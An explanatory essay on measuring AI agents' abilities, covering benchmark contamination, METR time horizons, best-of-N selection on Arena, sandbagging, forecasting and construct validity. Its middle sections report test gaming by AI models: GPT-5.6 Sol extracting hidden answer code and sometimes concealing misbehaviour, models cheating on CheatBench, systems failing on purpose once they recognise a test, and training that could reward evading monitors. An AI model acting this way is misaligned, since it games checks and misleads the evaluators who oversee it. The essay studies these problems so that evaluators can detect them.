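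Those higher scores may still be inflated, because a model can have seen a task in training without reproducing it. HumanEval+ uses the same programming problems as HumanEval but tests solutions more thoroughly, yet only 6.1% of its tasks count as leaked for ERNIE, probably because its reference solutions are different. The evaluator needs new tasks to find out what ERNIE can do.

Another check is to hide one answer option in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to guess it. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tried this on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three guessed the missing option much less often on newly generated questions than on three older benchmarks. Guessing a hidden option is weaker evidence than reproducing a whole task, since a model can sometimes guess an option from the pattern of the others.

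An evaluator can look for details of the hidden tests, the automatic checks that an agent isn't supposed to see, in the agent's output. One task in Terminal-Bench asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach and doesn't mention vocal ranges. When *Benchleaking* had Kimi K3.1 Pro list its instructions, the model gave all four ranges that the hidden tests check. When asked for its instructions, it stated hidden requirements in 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 of 66 for the older Kimi K3. During normal work, it did so in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for Kimi K3.

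The evidence in *Benchleaking* is limited because a language model did the counting and a musician might guess some of the vocal ranges from convention. An earlier study by Schaeffer and Räuker, which *Benchleaking* partly repeats, has stronger evidence. When they edited a task to contradict one of its hidden rules, the model kept following the old rule.

### Comparing old tasks with fresh ones

Evaluators can measure how much a leak inflates a score by writing a fresh test that is as similar as possible to the old one. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduces the best-known example, GSM1k, a test built to match GSM8K. People wrote 2,108 problems without help from language models. Reviewers rejected any problem for which a second person got a different answer, then matched the rest to GSM8K by number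 of steps and size of answer, which left 1,205 problems.

If the new problems were harder, every model would do worse on them, so Zhang and colleagues compared the difficulty of the two sets in three ways:

- People who saw four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- In 15 minutes, people solved 4.1 problems from GSM8K on average and 4.4 from GSM1k.
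- Two models trained only on older data did about equally well on both. (Such weak models solve so few problems that this check can't reveal much.)

The most affected models scored about 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and most versions of Phi and Mistral showed some drop. With this many problems, the difference has a standard error of about two points, so a drop of eight points is clear evidence of overfitting. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's problems tended to have larger drops. The best models of the time showed little or no drop.

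A small drop in score from GSM8K to the new problems doesn't prove that a model never saw GSM8K. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and its developer is unlikely to have kept GSM8K out of the training data for that model alone. Zhang and colleagues think it is more likely that a strong enough model can solve the problems whether or not it has seen them. A model with a large drop can also have real skill. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

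Changing existing tasks takes less work than writing new ones. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) replaced all the names and concepts in a logic benchmark, for example "animal" with "angel". Falcon3 10B did significantly worse, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 89.7% to 99.3% with the plain prompt. Contamination can't explain a rise, so changes in wording or luck can evidently move a score on this test by almost ten points. A drop of that size in one model is weak evidence of contamination unless other models' scores stay about the same.

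*Benchleaking* reports larger changes to coding tasks. The MaxxBench benchmark alters the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks and updates the tests to match. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell 13.3 points, from 75.8% on the originals to 62.5% on the altered tasks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell 15.8 points, from 83.8% to 68.0%. The full drops are evidence of overfitting only if the altered tasks are no harder than the originals. Testing a system that can't have trained on DeepSWE would help check this. If its score fell by ten points, only the remaining three to six points of the other systems' drops would need an explanation other than difficulty.

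An evaluator with no fresh tasks can compare benchmarks instead. Suppose models released before benchmark A came out score ten points lower on it than on benchmark B, while later models score the same on both. The later models may have trained on A, or they may have improved at what A measures. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) uses this kind of test to look for scores that rise after a benchmark's release.

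All these comparisons require many tasks. For a system that solves about 60% of tasks, the evaluator needs roughly 190 old tasks and 190 fresh ones for a ten-point drop to be twice its standard error. Our evaluator would learn almost nothing about contamination from ten fresh web-research tasks, though they would still improve her estimate of the agent's skill.

### Private tasks and METR's refit

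Keeping part of a test private from the start avoids having to write a parallel test later. About 85% of the tasks behind METR's time horizon are private. For open-weight models, METR gives the private tasks only to hosting companies that it has confirmed can run them without retaining data.

In its March 2026 research note, METR recalculated each model's horizon without the public tasks. Most 50% horizons rose or fell by no more than 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. To find out why, METR compared the model with its predecessor on the public tasks that the predecessor didn't always solve.

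| Public task | Source | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a chat model | RE-Bench | 0% | 100% |
| Code contests in Rust | RE-Bench | 25% | 100% |
| Scaling law | RE-Bench | 25% | 86% |
| Repairing an embedding | RE-Bench | 50% | 100% |
| Symbolic regression | HCAST | 0% | 83% |
| Local research | HCAST | 0% | 0% |

Almost all the difference comes from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and METR doubts that contamination is the cause. Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks. In RE-Bench tasks, the system has to optimise something, such as a program's speed, and Opus 4.6 is particularly good at optimisation tasks in general. METR suspects the result mainly shows how much a few tasks can change a time horizon.

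Anthropic's answer is useful but hard for outsiders to check, and a developer may not know about every copy in its data. The second reason is stronger because it can be tested. If it is right, the model should also do well on private optimisation tasks. The refit can't distinguish the explanations because all five RE-Bench tasks in the suite are public, so removing the public tasks removes them too. A better comparison would use public and private tasks of the same type and length. The lower figure is also well inside the original interval of 5 to 66 hours.

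Outsiders can't inspect private tasks for errors, and testing a commercial model means sending the tasks to its developer. Zhang and colleagues held back a small extra set of problems in case GSM1k leaked this way. They also promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, or earlier if open models did well enough on it.

### How a few tasks can move a horizon

A developer can raise a model's score without having the tasks if it knows their topics. The blog post *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, and that only 14 of METR's tasks at the time had human completion times in that range. A public paper describes the topic of every task in HCAST, the main source of these tasks. Most of the tasks in this range are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering. A developer could buy or generate training tasks on those topics, and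 might do so for commercial reasons without thinking about METR.

Solving eight of these 14 tasks instead of seven would lengthen the horizon by roughly 60% if the 14 tasks alone determined it, all had about the same length, and the slope was 0.6. METR's fit also includes shorter and longer tasks, which reduce the effect.

A gap in training can also lower the estimated horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, but its estimated horizon was only 59 minutes because it solved none of the two-to-four-hour tasks. There were only six of those, mostly cybersecurity contests. The post's guess is that Anthropic avoided training on cybersecurity because the skill is dangerous.

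The post also argues that using a logistic curve makes an exponential trend almost inevitable. A METR employee replied that other curves give the same trend, and a reader who estimated horizons without assuming any particular curve found a similar trend. A co-author of METR's original paper also replied, disagreeing with some of the post but putting the limited number and range of tasks near the top of his own list of problems.

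The post makes a good case that developers could easily inflate the horizon, but gives no evidence that any did so deliberately. METR's refit doesn't rule out deliberate inflation, because the private tasks cover many of the same topics as the public ones, and training on those topics would raise scores on both.

### When a system cheats during the test

Even a secret task can give a false success if the system finds a way to pass without solving it. Epoch AI warns that bugs in a test environment sometimes let agents access the scoring, and that agents with web access may find the original dataset or a page that republishes part of the problem (The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*). Our agent has a browser, so its four web research successes could include an answer copied from such a page.

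For METR's task suite, cheating means exploiting a bug in the environment or using a strategy the task forbids. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide how to score them.

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores such runs:

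| Cheating runs count as | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (METR discards them) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a system makes ten attempts at long tasks, with three honest successes, three honest failures and four cheating runs.

- **Counting cheating as failure** gives 30%. This answers a buyer's question, "How often will the system complete the task within the rules?" It can underestimate ability, because the system might have solved some of those four tasks honestly.
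- **Discarding the cheating runs** gives three out of six, or 50%. This estimates honest ability only if the system cheats equally often on attempts that would have succeeded and attempts that would have failed.
- **Counting cheating as success** gives 70%. This answers the question, "How often can the system satisfy the scorer by any means?" That may matter for security, but it doesn't measure the skill the task was meant to test.

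If the evaluator could prevent cheating and the system otherwise behaved the same way, its success rate on these ten attempts would be between 30% and 70%. More reviewers wouldn't narrow that range, because the attempts don't show what the system would have done without the shortcut.

Discarding runs in which the system cheated will usually give too high a figure, since a system has more reason to cheat when it is stuck. Suppose it succeeds honestly in half of its attempts and cheats in all the others. Discarding the cheating runs leaves only successes, so the score is 100%.

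METR doesn't consider any of the three horizons a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating runs leaves no data for several long tasks that would have been informative, and counting those runs as successes puts the horizon far beyond the longest task in the suite. The first figure follows METR's standard rule, and Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that this figure is about level with Claude Opus 4.6's horizon. But the figure treats every cheating run as evidence that the model couldn't solve the task.

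METR therefore based its main conclusion on other benchmark results, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend. These suggested that Sol wasn't far ahead of existing models in software and research. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

The best remedy is to close the loophole and rerun every attempt at the affected tasks, including the honest ones. Rerunning only the attempts with cheating inflates the score, just as rerunning only failures does. In the example of the system that cheats whenever it is stuck, it would cheat on half of its attempts. If only those were rerun, about half of them would succeed honestly, giving a total of 75%, although the true rate is 50%.

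She can also state the rules more clearly. METR believes that the prompt and task wording affect how often models cheat. Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety, a co-author of the new benchmark CheatBench, says that instructions such as "Do your own work" can help. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, CheatBench gives Claude Opus 5.5 an 11% probability of cheating, compared with 39% for Muse Spark 1.3 and 78% for Grok. Those rates apply to CheatBench's own tasks, but if the rates differ even half as much on another test, a ranking that counts cheating as failure will partly reflect how honest the models are.

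Undetected cheating still inflates the score. If a system solves 30% of tasks honestly, cheats on 40%, and reviewers catch four-fifths of the cheating, its apparent success rate is 38%. The evaluator can estimate how much cheating the reviewers miss by having someone read a random sample of the unflagged successes.

### Publishing the best of several results

A score can be inflated even if every attempt was honest. A developer who tests several equally good versions of a model and publishes only the highest score makes the same error as an evaluator who reports the score of her best prompt without retesting that prompt.

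For N equally good versions, the average inflation is a multiple of the standard error of one score. Chatbot Arena is a good example because it has allowed developers to test unreleased versions privately. It estimates each model's strength with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one model beats another is the logistic function of the difference between their abilities. On the Arena's scale, a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote. With n votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error is about 347/√n points, which gives these inflations:

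| Versions tested | Inflation, in standard errors | With 1,000 votes each | With 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta before its Llama 4 release in 2025, ten from Google, and none from academic labs. Publishing only the best version violates the Bradley-Terry model's assumption that the votes used for a rating are an unbiased sample.

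To show the effect on LMArena's real leaderboard, researchers entered the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. LMArena correctly replies that the scores' confidence intervals overlap, so the scores are consistent with identical models. Chance would produce a gap this large about a quarter of the time. But a developer who could publish the higher score and withdraw the lower one would still have gained four places by luck.

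The two sides disagree more about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives simulated gains of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the leaderboard's side, argues that these figures depend on how much the simulated versions differ, and that the researchers chose this amount arbitrarily. LMArena's own simulation used identical versions and gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is close to the 14 points in the table.

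In the note, LMArena also objects that picking a version that really is better isn't a bias. Suppose the true strengths of ten versions have a standard deviation of 15 points, and each score has a standard error of 11. On average, the highest score will be about 29 points above the mean of the ten versions. Of those, 19 points reflect a better model and 10 are luck. So LMArena is right that a simulation exaggerates the problem if it counts all 29 points as bias.

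The 19 points can still mislead in another way. The developer has chosen the version that Arena voters like best, and it may be no better at other work. A competitor with only one entry had no such choice. When Singh and colleagues entered two real variants of a larger model, they scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. (Several of the researchers had submitted models from their employer, Cohere, to the Arena, so they had a stake in the dispute as well as experience of it.)

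Fresh votes remove the effect of luck but not the advantage of having more versions to choose from. LMArena says the bias quickly disappears as new votes come in, but that depends on whether the old votes still count. If a model keeps its 3,000 votes from before release, another 3,000 will only halve the inflation.

The policy has since become more explicit. As of April 2026, all developers may test several versions privately, and a score based on votes cast before release stays preliminary until enough new votes arrive (Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*). Singh and colleagues wanted stricter rules that would limit the number of private versions and require the Arena to publish every score.

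An evaluator faces the same problem when a developer reports only its best run, or only the benchmarks on which its model did well. She should ask how many results the developer chose from, and retest the chosen system on new tasks. If she can't retest it, she can multiply the inflation in the table's second column by the standard error and subtract the result from the reported score, but this will overcorrect if the versions really differed.

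### Systems that recognise a test or hold back

An evaluator may also underestimate a system that notices it is in a test and deliberately performs below its ability. Recognising a test is a problem only if the system then behaves differently from how it would in use. People know when they are sitting an exam, and the exam can still measure what they know.

Researchers often measure test recognition by counting the runs in which a system remarks that it is being tested. For the same system, this count can differ several-fold between two test environments. A system may also recognise a test without saying so. The count is therefore a poor estimate of how often the system recognises a test, and an even poorer estimate of how often recognition changes the result.

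METR could read GPT-5.6 Sol's unedited reasoning and saw a good deal of reasoning about the test environment. It also reports that the model sometimes concealed misbehaviour. But its testing focused on capability, so METR doesn't estimate how often the model held back. The model's cheating is some evidence that it didn't hold back on those tasks, since a system that breaks the rules to get a higher score is unlikely to be failing on purpose. It could still hold back on a test of a dangerous skill.

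METR finds it reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this suggests that OpenAI would also have noticed something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. This could happen, for example, if training rewards models for evading their monitors, as Mazeika describes. METR says that a traditional test before release can't rule this out, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

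More failures don't help much either. Suppose the evaluator starts with three possibilities for a dangerous skill, and the system then fails ten tasks out of ten:

| Possibility | Probability before | Chance of ten failures | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| It lacks the skill | 50% | 100% | 91% |
| It has the skill, tries, and succeeds half the time | 45% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| It has the skill and always fails on purpose | 5% | 100% | 9% |

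The failures almost rule out the second possibility, but they don't help distinguish the first from the third. After a thousand more failures, the probability that the system is hiding the skill will still be 9%, and only a different kind of evidence can change it.

Evidence that a system is failing on purpose could include a score far below that expected from its results on related tasks, failures on easy tasks alongside successes on hard ones, or reasoning that mentions deliberate failure. The first two can also come from a broken test harness or ordinary unevenness in the system's abilities, so the evaluator should check those explanations first. Better elicitation can show that an earlier score was too low, but if the score doesn't improve, the system may still be underperforming deliberately.

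For such failures, she should write "the system didn't show this skill under these conditions". She should say the system lacks the skill only if she can explain why it would have tried.

### Why a latent-ability model doesn't correct these errors

An item response model adjusts for the difficulty of tasks, but not for whether they were leaked or gamed. It estimates ability from successes and failures, so it treats a recalled answer the same as one the system worked out.

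Suppose a system of ability 0 attempts 200 tasks, all with difficulty 0 and slope 1. It should solve about 100. If 50 of the tasks have leaked to this system alone, it will solve those 50 and about half of the rest, or about 125 in total. A score of 125 gives an estimated ability of 0.51, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.80. The interval excludes the true value, and adding more tasks with the same share of leaks would narrow it around the same wrong estimate. The error can be larger if the leaked tasks have steeper slopes than the rest.

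The fitted model does better if a task has leaked to every system, because they all solve it, so it looks easy and provides little information about their abilities. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues more generally that exposure lowers a task's discrimination. A fit that includes enough exposed systems would then give the task less weight. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies a similar idea to whole benchmarks. It gives a benchmark less weight when it stops separating the best recent models, and claims that this automatically suppresses contaminated benchmarks.

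That works only if the leak affects the leading models about equally. If it helps just one or two of them, the benchmark separates the leaders more sharply and gains weight. A leaked task's slope can also rise if the newest systems are both the strongest and the most likely to have seen it.

Unusual patterns in the results can reveal some of these problems. A system that solves leaked hard tasks but fails easier ones fits the model badly, so the evaluator knows which results to check. A system that cheats or deliberately fails equally often on every task may fit the model well even though its estimated ability is wrong. The model also can't correct for results that a developer never published.

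An evaluator who knows which tasks are public can add that to the formula:

P = σ(a(θ + δx − b)),

where x is 1 for public tasks and 0 for private ones, and δ is the system's extra advantage on public tasks. Suppose a system solves 60% of the private tasks and 75% of the public ones, and all have the same difficulty and a slope of 1. Then δ is about 0.7, and θ reflects only the private results. She needs enough private tasks to estimate θ, and difficulties from systems that haven't seen the public ones. Even then, δ wouldn't identify the cause of the advantage. For Claude Opus 4.6, for example, it would probably be positive whether the model had seen the RE-Bench tasks or was just good at optimisation.

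## Testing the estimate on new tasks and reporting it

A capability estimate is a prediction about tasks the system hasn't attempted yet. The evaluator can test it like a weather forecast, by writing down her probabilities, running new tasks and comparing the results with what she wrote. She has to write the probabilities down first because once she has seen the results, she can nearly always find a prior or a curve that fits them.

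### Scoring the predictions

The Brier score is the average of (q − y)², where q is the forecast probability of success and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25.

Suppose our evaluator runs one new task from each family. Her two sets of forecasts are the pooled estimates under the Beta(6, 4) prior and the agent's raw scores.

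| New task | Result | Pooled forecast | Squared error | Raw score | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code repair | Solved | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Data analysis | Solved | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| Web research | Failed | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Form filling | Failed | 0.69 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | | | 0.24 | | 0.33 |

The raw forecasts do worse because they put the chance of failure on the fourth form at zero. But if the agent had filled in that form, the pooled forecasts would have scored 0.14 and the raw forecasts 0.08. Four tasks are far too few to choose between the two methods.

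Even a perfect forecaster doesn't get zero. If the true chance of success is p, the expected score is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

For a task with success probability p = 0.6, the best possible expected Brier score is 0.24. So an evaluator should compare a forecast's Brier score with the scores of other forecasts of the same tasks.

Calibration is a separate check. Forecasts are calibrated if the agent succeeds on about 70% of the tasks given a 70% chance, and likewise for other probabilities. Suppose the agent has a 90% chance on half of the tasks and a 30% chance on the rest. Forecasting 60% for every task is calibrated, with an expected Brier score of 0.24. Forecasting 90% and 30% is also calibrated but gets a better score of 0.15, because it separates the easy tasks from the hard ones. Checking calibration takes a lot of data, since anything from 10 to 18 successes would be unremarkable on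 20 tasks with a true chance of 70%.

### Holding out whole families

An evaluator who can't get new tasks can hide the results of some old ones, make her estimate from the rest, and use it to predict the hidden results. If she hides one of ten web-research tasks, the other nine are a good guide to it because they used the same browser and may involve the same websites. Someone who wants to use the agent for a new kind of work has no results from such similar tasks, so the evaluator has to hide a whole task family to imitate that person's position.

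She gets the following results if she hides each of the agent's task families in turn and predicts it from the other three, starting from a flat prior.

| Hidden family | Forecast from the other three | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| Code repair | 56% | 90% |
| Data analysis | 68% | 60% |
| Web research | 76% | 40% |
| Form filling | 63% | 100% |

Over all 33 tasks, these forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than always saying 50%. If she instead hides one task at a time and predicts it from the rest of its own family, the score is 0.21. So her results tell her something about new tasks in the families she tested, but I see no sign that they would help with a fifth family. (Four families are very weak evidence either way.)

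Published work with much more data shows the same pattern. For example, the demand ratings of Zhou and colleagues predicted success less well on whole benchmarks left out of training than on familiar types of task.

The hidden results should not influence any part of the estimate. The Beta(6, 4) prior breaks this rule if she uses it to predict code repair, because the agent's code repairs helped determine its mean. Using the test tasks to choose a harness or prompt also breaks it. METR avoids this by adjusting its harness on a small development set and then testing on a separate, larger set of tasks.

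A good score on held-out families is evidence that the estimate predicts results on this kind of task. If one team wrote all the families and used one scorer, the evidence covers only tasks that team would write, graded by that scorer. The score doesn't show whether the tasks measure the ability they are named after, or whether the agent will do as well in a real job.

### Do the tasks measure the ability?

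A test of "reasoning" has what psychologists call construct validity if its scores are good evidence about reasoning, rather than about general knowledge or the ability to follow a required format.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how well language-model benchmarks do on this. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and screening by GPT-4o mini left 522. 29 experts read those and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

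| What the papers did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability they meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Drew at least some tasks at random from a defined range | 17.1% |
| Reported uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions were of contested ideas such as "harmlessness", so the meaning of a score may be open to dispute even when the paper defines what it measures. Few of the benchmarks used randomly sampled tasks, although an interval for performance on new tasks assumes random sampling.

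I'd treat the percentages as approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and those now get much of the attention.

Bean and colleagues give an example of how a test with no errors can still mislead. The AIME mathematics contest doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score wouldn't predict how well it does on the same problems with larger numbers, where language models struggle.

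Two of their recommendations would help our evaluator. The first is to test side skills separately. If the form-filling tasks require a strict output format, she should check whether the agent can produce that format when it has nothing else to do. The second is to read the failures and check whether the agent failed because it lacked the ability being tested. Three of the agent's six web-research failures happened because the harness cut off the page before the relevant passage. Those tasks tested the harness instead of the agent's research ability, and she should mention this when she reports the web-research estimate.

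With results from several systems, she can also check whether scores on her web-research tasks correlate with scores on other web-research tests (convergent validity) and correlate less with scores on tests of something else (discriminant validity). If the correlation is 0.6 with another web-research test but 0.85 with a coding test, her tasks may mostly measure the ability to write scripts. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts this method to 56 AI benchmarks.

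### Tests and real work

A valid test can still be tidier than the work it represents. METR reports that agents did worse on the messier tasks in its original time-horizon study. In later work, it found that their performance drops substantially when it judges the work as a whole instead of scoring it with a program. For example, a code fix can pass every test and still duplicate an existing function or leave the documentation wrong. If the firm's engineers would accept only six of our agent's nine repairs that pass the tests, then 90% and 60% are both correct success rates, the first by the tests and the second by the engineers' standard.

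In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones. For example, the tasks don't involve other agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource. He concludes that the graph is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. I think that goes too far. A test can rank systems correctly even if the hours it reports don't match anyone's working hours, though the mismatch still matters because people quote those hours.

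In November 2026, the futurist Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, compared those hours with data from inside two AI companies. He puts the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible assignments and faulty tools. The usual way to estimate a new model's horizon, extrapolating from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, gives roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long. Naam argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

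On 18 November, OpenAI published its latest estimates of how often agents complete research assignments without human help, grouped by how long the assignments would take a person. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) gives the rates for March and October. I've used METR's formula to turn these rates into rough horizons, treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

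| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% figures are less reliable than the 50% figures because they extrapolate from long tasks to very short ones. Taken at face value, they support Naam, because the 80% horizon is short and has hardly grown. But the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is fairly close to METR's trend, so both sides could cite the same data. A reader told only the 16-minute figure wouldn't guess that the agents complete nearly half of the tasks that take a person two to four hours.

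It is unclear how much of the gap between the companies' data and the benchmarks is real, because several differences in what they measure would produce a gap even if both were accurate.

METR times people who are new to the project. Naam notes that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster, and that METR knew this. If OpenAI's estimates assume its own researchers, that could account for a factor of up to ten, which would leave gaps of about threefold and fourfold.

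The nine-hour and six-hour benchmark figures are extrapolations. The highest 80% horizon that Naam shows from METR itself is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. That is 15 times OpenAI's figure, even though that model is older than the ones OpenAI's researchers were using by October.

An overall success rate depends on which tasks people delegate. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of assignments to monitor a training run but on only 25% of those to write code for inference systems (the software that runs finished models). If researchers gave them equal numbers of each, the overall rate would be 52%. With four times as many monitoring assignments as coding ones, the same agents would have a rate of 68%. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone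 on the road to self-improving AI* reports from OpenAI's September data that researchers were handing over more complex tasks, which would hide some of the agents' progress.

**What counts as success.** METR's tasks have clear instructions and a program that checks the result, whereas OpenAI's assignments come from people who may not have decided exactly what they want. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting.

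None of this shows that an agent with a nine-hour horizon can reliably do nine hours of an employee's work. METR doesn't claim that it can, but Naam is right that people read the chart that way. His argument about growth seems weaker to me, because it depends on the 80% threshold and on a changing mix of assignments. Google published data for only one period, so its data can't show growth. A better test would apply both kinds of scoring to the same tasks, with human times from people who know the project.

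Our evaluator can run a small version of that test. She can give the agent 20 real jobs from the firm, ask the people who requested them whether they would use each result as it stands, and compare the share they would use with the automatic scorer's pass rate.

### A report on the agent

Suppose she has to write up what she has now. The estimates below use the Beta(6, 4) prior.

| Task family | Solved | Estimate | 95% interval |
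|---|---|---|---|
| Code repair | 9 of 10 | 0.75 | 0.54 to 0.91 |
| Data analysis | 6 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.38 to 0.80 |
| Web research | 4 of 10 | 0.50 | 0.29 to 0.71 |
| Form filling | 3 of 3 | 0.69 | 0.43 to 0.90 |

These numbers mean little without the conditions. (The details here are as invented as the agent.)

| Condition | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Agent build 2.3, with the exact model version; no memory between tasks |
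| Date | 5 to 7 October 2026 |
| Tasks | Random draws from the firm's work last quarter, leaving out anything behind a login |
| Attempts | One per task |
| Prompt | One wording, attached in full; she tried no others |
| Harness | Browser and code execution; it cuts off web pages after 2,000 words |
| Limits | 200,000 tokens and one hour per task |
| Scoring | Automatic, then she reread all 33 transcripts |
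| Cheating rule | A success by a forbidden route counts as a failure; she found none |
| Not covered | Other harnesses, other wordings, other families, quality beyond what the scorer checks |

She should add the flat-prior estimates, such as 0.80 for form filling and 0.42 for web research, to show how much the prior matters. The intervals are somewhat too narrow because they leave out the effect of wording and uncertainty about the prior.

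Most readers will want an answer for their own mix of work. For the firm that does four-fifths web research and one-fifth code repair, the pooled estimates give 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.75, or 55%, with an interval from just under 40% to just over 70%. The interval is so wide that the firm may prefer to pay for more web-research tasks before it decides.

### "Did not" and "cannot"

That report doesn't justify saying that the agent can't do some kind of task. Saying it can't do the six web-research tasks it failed is a claim about every prompt, harness and number of attempts that somebody might reasonably try, so it needs much more evidence than a record of those failures.

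A few failures are weak evidence that a system lacks a skill. Starting from a flat prior, ten failures on ten separate tasks leave a 5% chance that the success rate is above 24%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 failures in a row. Even a 1% success rate may be too high for a dangerous skill, because someone who can make 100 independent attempts and recognise a success has a 63% chance of getting one.

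Repeated attempts at the same task are useful here because they can reveal a rare success. Bean and colleagues describe an experiment by Phuong and colleagues in which the highest scores came from answers that the models seldom produced. The models could solve the tasks but were unlikely to do so on any given attempt, so trying each task only once would probably have missed this ability.

Before writing "cannot", I would want the evaluator to have:

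- confirmed that the tasks are solvable, for example because a person solved them with the same tools and limits
- tried several harnesses and prompts, with a budget close to what a determined user would spend
- read the transcripts and found the agent failing at the skill itself, with no sign that it was holding back
- found an explanation for the failures, such as a missing tool or a simpler step that it also fails every time.

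The explanation matters most, because it gives a reason to expect failure on tasks nobody has run. Our evaluator has an explanation for only one narrow claim, which is that the agent can't read past the first 2,000 words of a web page with this harness. The harness never passes the rest of the text to the model. She could make this claim after reading the harness's code, without running another task, but it would stop being true as soon as somebody changed the limit.
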